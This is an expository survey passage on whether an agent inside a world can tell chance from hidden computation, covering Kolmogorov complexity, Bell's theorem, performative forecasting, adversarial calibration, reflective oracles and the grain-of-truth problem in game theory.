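If future rewards are discounted, an agent can closely estimate the best value it can achieve. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and loses a tenth of its value with every step of delay. All rewards after the first hundred steps are then worth less than 0.0003 in total, so the agent can leave them out of its estimate. But Madani and colleagues proved that, even with discounting, it is undecidable whether some policy achieves more than an exact threshold.

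### Knowing every transition probability

An agent that knows every transition probability can calculate the exact chance that any plan it considers will succeed, by multiplying the tables. But it may never learn the chance of some other events that the laws describe. In a world with a universal machine beside a fair coin, for instance, it may never learn the chance that the coin lands heads and the machine eventually halts. It then has no single known chance to adopt as its credence under the Principal Principle. If its credence that the machine halts is c, its credence in the combined event should be c/2, but it can't work out from the transition probabilities what c should be.

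Similarly, an agent that tries every plan in order of length will eventually find one above the threshold if any exists, but if none exists, it may search forever without learning this. In the worlds built from two-counter machines, it could spend a billion years finding only plans that succeed less than 1 percent of the time and still have no general way to tell whether a longer plan would succeed 99 percent of the time.

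## Can an agent inside the world tell chance from hidden computation?

Suppose an agent has watched a device produce a million 0s and 1s and wants to know whether they came from a chance process or a hidden program. The record alone can't rule out either. A program could have printed exactly those digits, because a program can contain the whole list. A fair coin could also have produced them, since it gives every list of a million tosses the same tiny chance. So the agent can find evidence, such as a pattern in the digits, but not proof.

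### Digits that pass every affordable test

An agent can look for patterns by betting. It starts with one dollar and, before each digit, stakes part of its money on 0 or 1 at even odds. If the digits come from a fair coin, its chance of ever reaching a thousand dollars is at most 1 in 1,000. If it makes much more than that, it has probably found a pattern.

But a deterministic program can stop the agent from getting rich. Suppose the agent has a thousand betting strategies and gives each one dollar. Before printing a digit, the program runs all the strategies and calculates how much money they would have in total after a 0 and after a 1. Because the odds are even, the average of these two totals equals the current total, so at least one of them is no higher. The program prints the digit that leads to the lower total. The strategies together never have more than a thousand dollars, so no single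 strategy can either. If one strategy always stakes a tenth of its money on 1, for example, the long-run share of 1s can't stay above about 53 percent.

The program has to compute more than the agent does, because it runs all the agent's strategies. An agent with enough computing power to run the program could predict every digit. *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (Bendersky, Senno and colleagues, 2016) uses a general version of this idea. An infinite sequence is t-random if no betting strategy that runs within a time limit t can win unlimited money on it. For any computable t, a program with somewhat more time can print a t-random sequence.

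Practical generators usually stretch a short secret seed into a long list of digits. An agent that knows the generator but not its 128-bit seed could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, which would take about ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ seeds a second. Nobody has proved that no faster way exists. Svozil (2021), in *Quantum randomness is chimeric*, says that passing the standard statistical tests is "of little consolation" to someone who wants to certify a quantum device as random, and that other natural sources do about as well on those tests.

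### Why the agent can't prove that no short program exists

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits σ is the length of the shortest program that prints it and halts. Landsman (2020), in *Indeterminism and Undecidability*, writes it as

$$K(\sigma) = \min\{|\tau| : U(\tau) = \sigma\}$$

where U is a fixed universal machine, τ is a program written in bits, and |τ| is its length. (For technical reasons, no program may be the beginning of another.) Choosing a different universal machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits.

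The first million binary digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. Most strings of that length have no such program. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of n bits can be compressed by more than ten bits. If the agent finds a program more than 100 bits shorter than its record, it can safely reject the hypothesis that a fair coin produced the record, because a fair coin had less than a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of producing anything so compressible. It can't conclude that the device is deterministic, because records from a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads can also be compressed, to about 0.881 bits per toss.

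An infinite sequence is 1-random if some fixed number c satisfies

$$K(x_1x_2\ldots x_N) \ge N - c$$

for every N. In other words, no program can compress any of its beginnings by more than c bits. A fair coin tossed forever produces such a sequence with probability 1. No program can print a 1-random sequence, because that program, together with the number N, would be a very short description of the first N digits.

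Being 1-random is a stronger property than being uncomputable. If we insert a 0 after every digit of an uncomputable sequence, the result is still uncomputable, but anyone can predict half of its digits. Having the right digit frequencies doesn't make a sequence 1-random either. The sequence 0123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, is predictable even though it contains every block of decimal digits as often as a random sequence would.

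In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin proved that any sound theory with enough arithmetic has some number C such that it can't prove K(σ) > C for any string σ. The main idea of the proof, as Landsman explains it, is to use a program that searches the theory's proofs, one after another, for a proof that some string has a complexity of more than a million bits, and then prints that string. If this program were 10,000 bits long and found such a proof, the string it printed would have a complexity of at most 10,000 bits, so the theory would have proved something false. A sound theory therefore contains no such proof, even though most strings longer than a million bits have a complexity above a million.

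A theory can therefore prove only finitely many strings random. An agent that keeps recording coin tosses will soon have a record that is almost certainly incompressible, but it can't prove this.

### Deterministic and chancy models of one record

Even if the agent could prove that its record was incompressible, the world might still be deterministic, because the record's digits could have been hidden in the world's initial state. *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (Werndl, 2009) gives the example of a particle moving around a unit square. At each tick, its horizontal position doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, we subtract 1. In binary, this removes the first digit after the point, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011. The vertical position stores the removed digits, which makes the motion reversible.

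Suppose the agent can see only whether the particle is in the left half of the square (0) or the right half (1). A particle that starts at x = 0.1011… produces the observations 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on. If the possible starting points are spread evenly over the square, the observations have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin.

A better instrument helps only for a while, as with the chaotic system that Moore used for comparison, which also shifts digits. If the agent can read ten binary digits of x, each tick shifts the reading and adds a new digit at the end. A random law that shifts the other nine digits and sets the tenth by a coin toss would give the same readings with the same probabilities. Werndl proves that random processes whose next state depends only on the present one can match several deterministic systems used in science in this way, at every level of precision.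 Werndl (2011), in *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions*, extends this to continuous time and concludes that we can't choose between two such descriptions by comparing their probabilities.

Every chancy process also has a deterministic counterpart. In this counterpart, the world's state is a complete list of past and future outcomes, the law moves one place along the list at each tick, and the agent sees only the current entry. Werndl calls this "a cheat", because the state was built to contain the outcomes. Nobody knows whether every chancy process has a deterministic counterpart without this flaw, but some do. For example, certain Newtonian systems of colliding hard balls can produce observations as random as the throws of a die.

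### What Bell's theorem excludes

In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved a theorem about hidden variables, which are properties missing from the quantum description that might fix the outcomes of measurements. Imagine a source that sends one particle of each pair to laboratory 1 and the other to laboratory 2. Each laboratory chooses between two settings and gets the result +1 or −1. Suppose the hidden state of each pair fixes what either laboratory would get with either setting, regardless of the other laboratory's choice. Write A and A′ for the two results in laboratory 1, and B and B′ for those in laboratory 2. Then

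$$AB + AB' + A'B - A'B' = A(B+B') + A'(B-B')$$

One of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the whole expression is always 2 or −2. Its average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2. But quantum mechanics predicts an average as far from zero as 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments agree.

Besides fixed results, the derivation assumes locality, meaning that the setting in one laboratory doesn't affect the result in the other. It also assumes that the settings are statistically independent of the pairs' hidden states. Each laboratory can use only one setting per pair, so physicists have to estimate the four averages from different pairs, which works only if each group of pairs is typical. *On Superdeterministic Rejections of Settings Independence* (Ciepielewski, Okon and Sudarsky, 2020) derives the same limit for local theories in which the hidden state fixes only the chances of the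 results. So the experiments don't force a choice between determinism and chance. In ordinary quantum mechanics, outcomes happen by chance, but the theory also predicts correlations that no local hidden state could explain.

A determinist can give up locality. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions, and they are guided by a wave through which a measurement setting in one laboratory can instantly influence a particle in the other. The theory reproduces the quantum predictions if the initial positions follow the Born rule, the quantum formula for the probabilities of outcomes. Nobody can use the influence to send a message, because nobody can know or control the positions precisely enough.

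The other option, superdeterminism, is to deny that the settings are independent of the particles. Ciepielewski and colleagues retell a story in which a dishonest manufacturer programs two machines to display fabricated results, and the experimenters' assistants persuade them to use the settings that match those results. The results then exceed Bell's limit, although nothing has travelled faster than light. Real experiments have chosen their settings using the digits of π, television shows, light from distant quasars and input from about 100,000 volunteers. Superdeterminists have to say that all these sources were correlated with the particles in the way needed to produce the observed results. Critics reply that if we took such correlations seriously, we could dismiss any experiment, including randomised medical trials.

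Ciepielewski and colleagues built a local, superdeterministic model that reproduces all the predictions of quantum mechanics. They argue that it needs only a simple initial state and doesn't undermine experiments in general, but they consider it needlessly complicated and no better than its nonlocal rivals. They also stress that the independence of the measurement settings has nothing to do with free will, which seems right, since light from a quasar can determine the settings without anyone choosing them.

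### Does quantum randomness rule out determinism?

Landsman argues that we can exclude both of these options if we look at whole sequences of outcomes and not just averages. According to the Born rule, a quantum coin toss repeated forever will almost surely give a 1-random sequence. A hidden-variable theory explains the nth outcome in two steps. A function h gives the hidden state in the nth run, and a function g gives the outcome for that state:

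$$x_n = g(h(n))$$

Landsman then asks where h comes from. If the theory supplies h, it also gives the whole sequence of outcomes. But by another of Chaitin's theorems, a theory of this kind can compute only finitely many digits of a 1-random sequence, so the outcomes can't be 1-random. If the theory doesn't supply h, something else has to pick the hidden states at random, and Landsman thinks this defeats the purpose of having a deterministic theory. Similarly, he says ordinary coins can't be fair unless their randomness has a quantum source.

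Landsman acknowledges that he uses a "stronger (yet compelling)" notion of determinism than usual. A theory can be deterministic in the usual sense without specifying the world's state at any time, but Landsman requires the theory to supply the hidden states.

For Werndl's particle, almost every starting point in the square has a 1-random sequence of binary digits. If the particle starts at one of these points, the left-right record is 1-random, even though the starting point and a very simple law fix every entry. Each state follows from the one before, so nothing outside the system has to choose a new hidden state at each tick. A supporter of Bohmian mechanics can say the same about the initial state of the universe. This doesn't explain why the universe began in a typical state, but a deterministic law doesn't have to explain that.

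Landsman's argument also seems to depend on the assumption that a theory can fix a sequence only by computing it. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a certain universal machine will halt when fair coin flips determine its program. Its binary digits are 1-random, but a finite formula defines them. A law that set the nth outcome equal to the nth digit of Ω would determine every outcome, although no program could compute them all. Landsman concedes in a footnote that a rigorous argument would need an exact definition of what it means for a theory to describe its outcomes, and that equating "deterministic" with "computable" would be too easy.

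Şahin (2021), in *Comments on indeterminism and undecidability*, largely accepts Landsman's conclusion for infinite sequences but raises two objections. One is that an algorithm we can never know might produce the outcomes. Şahin sometimes says that an algorithm could generate a 1-random sequence, but no ordinary program can, whether or not we know it. The outcomes may, however, only *seem* 1-random to us because we can't find the program that produces them. Şahin adds that Bell's theorem excludes such a program if it works locally and the measurement settings are independent of it.

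The other objection is that if time is finite, all the quantum coin tosses that will ever happen form one finite list, and some program prints it. Landsman bases a finite version of his argument on Chaitin's theorem about finite strings. But that theorem limits what a theory can prove about a string's complexity, and a program can print a string without proving anything about it. Landsman himself expects deterministic theories to be hard to refute by experiment, because nobody can identify enough of the random strings that would count against them.

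### Computable boxes that leak messages

A deterministic theory in which a program calculates the outcomes is easier to test. Take two distant boxes, one belonging to Alice and the other to Bob. In round n, Alice gives her box a setting x and Bob gives his a setting y, each 0 or 1. Let dₙ be the nth binary digit of π, and suppose the boxes print

$$A = d_n, \qquad B = d_n \oplus (x \cdot y)$$

where ⊕ means that B is the opposite of dₙ if x and y are both 1, and equal to dₙ otherwise. If we replace each printed 0 with −1, the average in Bell's argument is 4, well beyond even the quantum limit. To someone who doesn't recognise the digits of π, Bob's output looks like coin tosses whatever Alice does. But once Bob works out the rule, he can set y = 1 and compare his output with dₙ. If they match, Alice chose 0, and if they differ, she chose 1. Alice can now send him messages faster than light.

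Bendersky and colleagues prove that something similar holds for any deterministic boxes that violate a Bell inequality, provided that a program computes their outputs and Alice and Bob know an upper limit on its running time. Bob lists the programs that run within the limit and predicts with the first one that fits the results so far. He drops a program when it predicts wrongly, and only finitely many programs come before the correct one on his list, so after finitely many mistakes he always predicts his box correctly.

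To learn the rule, Bob also has to know Alice's settings, so the two agree in advance to use some rounds for learning and the rest for messages. They mix the rounds according to a t-random sequence, which is computable but too hard for the boxes' program to exploit. If they alternated instead, the boxes might follow one rule in odd rounds and another in even rounds.

Bendersky and colleagues conclude that if nobody can send signals faster than light, we must accept "truly unpredictable physical processes". This conclusion depends on the time limit, which they defend with a physical bound on computing speed, about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second for a kilogram of matter. A mechanism underlying known physics might not obey that bound. Bob also never knows when he has finished learning, and nobody can say in advance how long it will take, so the boxes may still be computable even if he hasn't received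 a message after a billion rounds. Bohmian mechanics is compatible with the result because its initial positions are random and unknowable, so no program Bob could learn would generate them.

*An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) reaches a related conclusion without a time limit. It concerns certain quantum correlations that laboratories can produce. If signalling is impossible and the sequences of measurement settings are incompressible, the outcomes must be uncomputable, even for someone who knows the settings. An agent can't use this to show that its world contains uncomputable sequences unless it already assumes that the sequences of settings are uncomputable.

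### Unpredictable for whom?

An agent may care less about where outcomes come from than whether it could ever predict them. *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (Abbott, Calude and Svozil, 2015) defines predictability relative to the agent's instruments. Each instrument, or "extractor", gives the agent a finite amount of information about the state of the world without disturbing that state. The agent's program uses this information to forecast 0 or 1, or makes no forecast. An experiment is predictable for a set of instruments if some program, using one of them, can make as many correct forecasts as we like and never a wrong one, whichever algorithm resets and repeats the experiment.

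Suppose an agent lets the particle in Werndl's square move for twenty ticks and then records which half it is in. The result is the 21st binary digit of the particle's starting position. An agent can predict it if its instruments can read 21 digits of that position, but not if they can read only 20. The laws of a world can themselves limit an agent's instruments, as in the deterministic toy theory of Fankhauser and colleagues, where no agent can learn both the position and the momentum of a particle.

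Abbott and colleagues apply this to quantum complementarity, the principle that measuring one property of a particle can make another inaccessible. If complementarity limits the agent's instruments, the agent can't predict some outcomes, even if every particle has definite values for both properties. They construct a deterministic machine that exhibits complementarity and produces outcomes in a repeating cycle. An agent might guess the cycle from past outcomes, but it would have no instrument to reveal the next outcome directly.

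In their earlier paper, *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014), the agent can use any extractor. Even then, some quantum outcomes are unpredictable if no value exists before the measurement. Abbott and colleagues base this on the Kochen–Specker theorem, which shows that for many quantum systems, the measurable properties can't all have definite values in advance if each value is independent of which other properties are measured with it. Bohmian mechanics does not meet that condition. So an agent can infer that no instrument would help it predict these outcomes only if it has already ruled out theories of this kind.

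### What each verdict assumes

An agent can sometimes get very strong evidence of hidden computation. Suppose it finds a 300-bit program that correctly predicts the next thousand binary digits from a device. A fair coin would have had a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching them all. Even if the agent initially thought the coin 2³⁰⁰ times as likely as the program, it should now favour the program by 2⁷⁰⁰ to one. It only needs to have given the program some reasonable credence at the start. This is evidence about only one device, so there may still be chance elsewhere in the world.

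Failing to find a program can't give the agent comparable evidence for chance. Each failure rules out only a program it has tried. The digits could still come from a generator too slow for the agent to run. If the agent has no reason to expect one record from this generator more than another, any digits it sees are as probable under this hypothesis as under a fair coin, so its relative credence in the two shouldn't change.

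To conclude that a process involves chance, the agent therefore needs a theory as well as a record. In the quantum case, it can use Bell's theorem if it assumes that no hidden influence passes between the laboratories when someone changes a setting, and that the settings are independent of the particles. An agent that prefers determinism has to reject one of these assumptions. If it accepts hidden influences, it must also explain why nobody has used them to send a message. An initial state with endless random digits would explain this, but a finite world cannot hold one. In a finite deterministic world with hidden influences, the rule that produces the outcomes would have to be too hard for Bob to learn in the time he has.

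## Can a prediction be correct if it changes what it predicts?

Holton's box makes every forecast wrong because the predictor must name one of two colours, so a correct forecast would require P = not-P. But a forecast can also be a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of drivers who will take a road or the chance that a device will act. With more values to choose from, a forecaster can sometimes find one that stays correct after people hear it.

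### Forecasts that the public reads

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon each used a theorem from topology to show that correct public forecasts can exist.

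Suppose a traffic office forecasts the share p of drivers who will take the coast road tomorrow. Some drivers avoid crowds, so the share who actually take it is 0.8 − 0.5p. If the office forecasts 80 percent, only 40 percent will go. A correct forecast has to satisfy

$$p = 0.8 - 0.5p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{0.8}{1.5} \approx 0.533$$

If the office publishes 53.3 percent, about 53.3 percent of drivers will go.

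A correct forecast exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that it doesn't jump as the forecast changes. If r(p) is the share who go after hearing the forecast p, then r(p) lies between 0 and 1, so the gap r(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. A continuous gap must therefore equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a correct forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of many numbers at once. For example, any continuous rule that moves each point of a solid cube to a point of the same cube leaves at least one point where it was.

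The office may be able to find the correct forecast by repeated correction, which never works against Holton's box. If it starts with 0 and keeps replacing its forecast with the share that would result, it gets 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55. Each error is half the previous one. If drivers responded so strongly that the share changed by more than the forecast did, each correction would overshoot by more than the last, although a correct forecast would still exist.

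No real population responds continuously, because a hundred drivers can't split into 53.3 and 46.7. This matters little if each driver changes their mind at a different forecast. The actual share then changes by one driver at a time, so there is a forecast that is wrong by at most one driver, or 1 percentage point. The error can be much larger if many people react to the same number, for instance if half of them stay at home whenever the forecast is above 50 percent. A counterpredictive device is like a population of one, whose change of mind moves the share from 100 percent to 0.

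A correct public prediction is harder to guarantee in markets than in this example. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### A counterpredictive device with a coin

Suppose a device receives a forecast p of the chance that it will act. It acts if p is below 0.5, refrains if p is above 0.5, and tosses a fair coin to decide if p is 0.5. Any forecast below 0.5 is wrong because the device will certainly act, and any forecast above 0.5 is wrong because it certainly won't. A forecast of 0.5 is correct because the coin gives the device an even chance of acting. Without the coin, the device must either act or refrain at 0.5, so no forecast is correct.

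This solution needs real chance. In a deterministic world, the device's chance of acting is always 0 or 1, so 0.5 could only be a reasonable credence for someone who can't predict the coin. The correct forecast is also fragile, because a forecast of 0.5001 would be wrong about the chance by about 0.5. And it is uninformative, because its expected surprise is one bit, the same as for someone who knows nothing about the device.

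Other devices have more than one correct forecast. If a device acts with whatever probability the forecast gives, every forecast from 0 to 1 is correct, and the forecaster partly chooses what will happen by choosing among them. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a forecast of 1 has an expected squared error of 0 because the device is certain to act. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can match the probabilities of outcomes exactly while explaining none of the variation in them, even when other forecasts would have done much better.

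### Calibration against an adversary

A forecaster that makes many forecasts might settle for being right on average. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 30 percent probability happen 30 percent of the time in the long run. He proves that a forecaster must expect to be well calibrated if its credences obey the laws of probability and it updates them on the evidence.

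Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that this expectation can be wrong. Suppose an adversary controls the weather and knows the forecaster's rule. When the forecast chance of rain is x, the adversary makes it rain with a chance of

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } x \le \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 1 - x & \text{if } x > \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

The chance of rain after a forecast of x never equals x. It rains on about 80 percent of the days when the forecast is 30 percent, and on about 30 percent of the days when the forecast is 70 percent. Dawid's theorem is still true, because the forecaster gave such a record a probability of zero in advance.

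The same argument works against every deterministic forecaster, Bayesian or not. The adversary can calculate the forecasts from the forecaster's rule and the past weather, as Scriven's chooser can, so it doesn't have to hear them. It doesn't need chance either, since it could make rain fall on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50 percent.

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated whatever the weather does, if it picks its forecasts partly at random and the weather can't depend on the random draw. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives an example in which the forecaster announces a 70 percent chance of rain with probability 1/3 and a 50 percent chance with probability 2/3.

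One way to do this is to use a fixed scale of forecasts, such as 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and keep a running gap for each one. The gap is the number of rainy days that followed the forecast minus the number it implied. The gap can't be negative for a forecast of 0 percent or positive for a forecast of 100 percent. So either some forecast has a gap of zero, and the forecaster announces it, or two neighbouring forecasts have gaps of opposite sign, with the lower forecast's gap positive and the upper's negative. This is a stepwise version of the coast road argument.

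Suppose the gap is +6 at 40 percent and −3 at 50 percent. The forecaster announces 40 percent with probability 1/3 and 50 percent with probability 2/3, making the forecast with the larger gap less likely. The total error, measured as the sum of the squared gaps, is 36 + 9 = 45. It rises on average by 0.69 if it rains and by 0.62 if it stays dry, so the adversary gains almost nothing by choosing the weather. If the adversary could see the draw first, it would make it rain after 40 percent and keep it dry after 50 percent, and the average rise would be 4.69. As long as the draw stays hidden, the gaps remain small compared with the number of days, and a finer scale makes them smaller.

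Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe an adversary that sees everything the forecaster does except its random draws. If the adversary sees those too, or if the forecaster doesn't randomise, the calibration error may never shrink. They also remove the need for randomness by changing the scoring. The forecaster names two nearby probabilities, such as 49 and 51 percent, and the judge counts whichever is closer to the outcome. A forecaster that randomises may need very little randomness. According to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), Sham Kakade and Foster noticed that for some kinds of calibration it is enough to calculate a forecast deterministically and then round it slightly at random.

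Foster and Vohra's theorem doesn't apply to Holton's box or to the device without a coin, because they respond to the announcement and so to the result of the draw. Perdomo shows that a forecaster in such cases can still learn a randomised rule that passes a wide range of chosen calibration tests, even when a small change in the announced forecast can make the outcome jump. Against the device without a coin, for example, it could announce 0.49 and 0.51 equally often. The device acts after every 0.49 and never after 0.51, so it acts half the time, which matches the average forecast. The forecaster will pass any test that compares these averages or that treats 0.49 and 0.51 almost alike. But each forecast is wrong by about one half every time, and checking the two announcements separately will reveal this.

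### Machines that ask about one another

Two agents that predict each other both face this difficulty. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If each runs the other to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes. They can't both predict correctly by some other method either, because each would then choose the side that wins, and only one player can win.

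Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that a halting oracle, an imaginary device that decides whether any ordinary program halts, wouldn't solve this. It lets a player predict ordinary programs, but in general it doesn't let a player predict another program that also consults it. So they define a different device. A reflective oracle O answers questions of the form "Does machine M output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where M can toss coins and can also consult O. For machines that always finish with a 0 or a 1, the oracle has to satisfy

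$$\Pr(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad \Pr(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0$$

where 1 means yes and 0 means no. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

This last rule covers machines that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a machine L queries the oracle about whether L will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below one half, L would probably output 1, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making q equal to 1. If q were above one half, L would probably output 0, so the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, making q equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be ½. L is the counterpredictive device with a coin, except that the randomness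 now comes from the oracle.

To prove that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently, Fallenstein and colleagues consider an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1. The list gives, for each question, the chance that the oracle answers 1, and for each machine, the chance that the machine outputs 1. We can revise any such list by recalculating every entry from the others:

- If a machine is about to toss a fair coin, its new chance is the average of the chances it would have after heads and after tails. If it is about to consult the oracle, we average in the same way, but weight the two cases by the oracle's chance of giving each answer.
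- For a question about M and p, the new chance is 1 if M's chance is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.

A list that is one of its own permitted revisions describes a reflective oracle. Such a list exists by Kakutani's theorem, which covers rules that permit a set of revisions for each list. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because it requires a continuous rule, and the entry for a question jumps between 0 and 1. Roughly, Kakutani's theorem requires that each set contain every point between any two of its members, and that the limit of a series of permitted revisions also be permitted. The first condition holds because the oracle can answer at random, so every value from 0 to 1 is permitted at the jump. Since the list is infinite, the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem. If the oracle could only answer with certainty,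 L would make a consistent list impossible.

The full theorem also covers machines that may run forever. If a machine does run forever, the oracle can treat it as if it had output 0 or 1, as long as it does so consistently. Suppose a machine outputs 1 if a certain program halts and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 if the program halts, but it may also answer 1 if the program doesn't, so an answer of 1 wouldn't show whether the program halts.

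### Equilibrium from a single question

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 1 and 0. Let u₁ and u₀ be their expected payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

The agent then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. It therefore takes the better action, or follows the oracle's answer if the two are equally good. The payoffs may depend on other agents that choose in the same way, but each agent only has to ask the oracle one question, so they don't simulate each other endlessly.

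In Matching Pennies, let a and b be the chances that the first and second players show heads. The first player's question reduces to whether b is above one half, and the second player's to whether a is below one half. If b were above one half, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and b would be 0. If b were below one half, the first player would always show tails, so the second would always show heads and b would be 1. Therefore b is exactly one half. So is a, because otherwise the second player would always show the same side and b would be 0 or 1.

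This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for each of a game's equilibria, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. So what the agents do can also depend on which oracle they use. If two drivers care only about keeping to the same side of the road, one reflective oracle will make both keep left and another will make both keep right.

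### The grain-of-truth problem

These players know each other's programs. Without that knowledge, players have to learn from experience, and a Bayesian player can't learn to expect a strategy that it ruled out at the start. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game will come close to playing a Nash equilibrium if each starts with some credence, however small, in the strategies the others actually use. They called this credence a grain of truth.

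The players also choose their strategies based on their beliefs. So the grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in their class cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever credences a player has in these strategies, its best response is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside the class.

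The class of all computable strategies doesn't work either. No computable player can learn to predict every strategy in it, because a computable opponent could calculate the player's predictions and do the opposite. Leike and colleagues solve the problem by giving every player the same reflective oracle. Their class contains every strategy that a machine with this oracle can compute, including all the ordinary computable ones. Such a machine can also combine its credences over the whole class into a single prediction and compute a best response to it, so the best response belongs to the class.

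Several earlier theorems seemed to show that no large class could work. One, by the economist John Nachbar, assumes that each randomised strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the randomised strategy takes with at least some minimum probability. This assumption fails here, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. One strategy in the class queries the oracle in round t to find what the tth machine would do, then does the opposite, so every deterministic machine in the class acts differently from this strategy in some round.

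Foster and Peyton Young proved another such theorem. If we change the players' payoffs by small random amounts, two actions are almost never equally good, so rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle has enough influence over the players' predictions to make two actions exactly equal in value. The reply seems correct, but it means the solution depends on exact ties, just as the device with a coin depends on a forecast of exactly 0.5.

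A grain of truth may not be enough for players to reach an equilibrium if they don't know which game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian players play Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, and the second could do much better by varying its play. But each is almost certain from the start that it would get nothing forever if it ever departed from its routine, so neither experiments, and they never reach an equilibrium.

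Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. Each player picks one hypothesis about its environment at random, according to its current credences, does what would be best if that hypothesis were true, and after a while picks again. This makes the players explore enough that, in any computable game, the chance that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that it neither correctly formulated nor fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned ordinary Bayesian players in a known game. They supply the missing proof. The players' shared prior is itself a strategy in the class, and the machine that computes it uses its own text to query the oracle about its own predictions. With this prior, Bayesian players in any computable repeated game eventually play almost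 as they would in a near-equilibrium. They don't need to randomise or to know that their opponents are Bayesian. Their 2024 paper also extends the method to games with more than two actions and to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour.

### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a machine could calculate the oracle's chance of answering 1 to a question about that machine, then output 0 if the chance was above one half and 1 otherwise. Because the machine doesn't use randomness, the oracle would have to predict its output with certainty, but the machine would then output the opposite of the prediction.

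Leike and colleagues prove, however, that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right values, although it never indicates when they have. At stage k, their program assigns rough probabilities to the oracle's answers to the first k questions, runs the machines in those questions for k steps, and checks for contradictions. If it can't extend its guesses to the next stage, it goes back and changes an earlier one. It returns to each stage only finitely many times, so the guesses eventually settle. The strategies that lead to equilibrium are also limit-computable, and Wyeth and colleagues prove the same for games with more than two actions. But an agent that has to act now can't tell whether the program will later change the current guess.

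The players also have to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for real agents, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

Finally, the oracle's random answers must stay hidden from opponents. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the oracle draws each random answer independently, even when two players ask the same question. If it repeated its answers, the second player in Matching Pennies could ask the first player's question, learn which side the first would show, and win every round. In a deterministic world, a program could supply the draws, but they would stay hidden only from opponents who lacked its secret seed or the computing power to reproduce its output.

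## What should an agent believe about a computation it has not finished?

Suppose an agent has a credence of one half that a fair coin will land heads, and the same credence that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even. Thinking harder before the toss won't improve the first credence, because it already matches the coin's chance of landing heads. The second is one half only because the agent hasn't done the arithmetic, which an ordinary computer could finish quickly without observing anything new. The coin could land either way, but one of the two answers about the digit is logically impossible, just as 7 × 8 cannot be 54.

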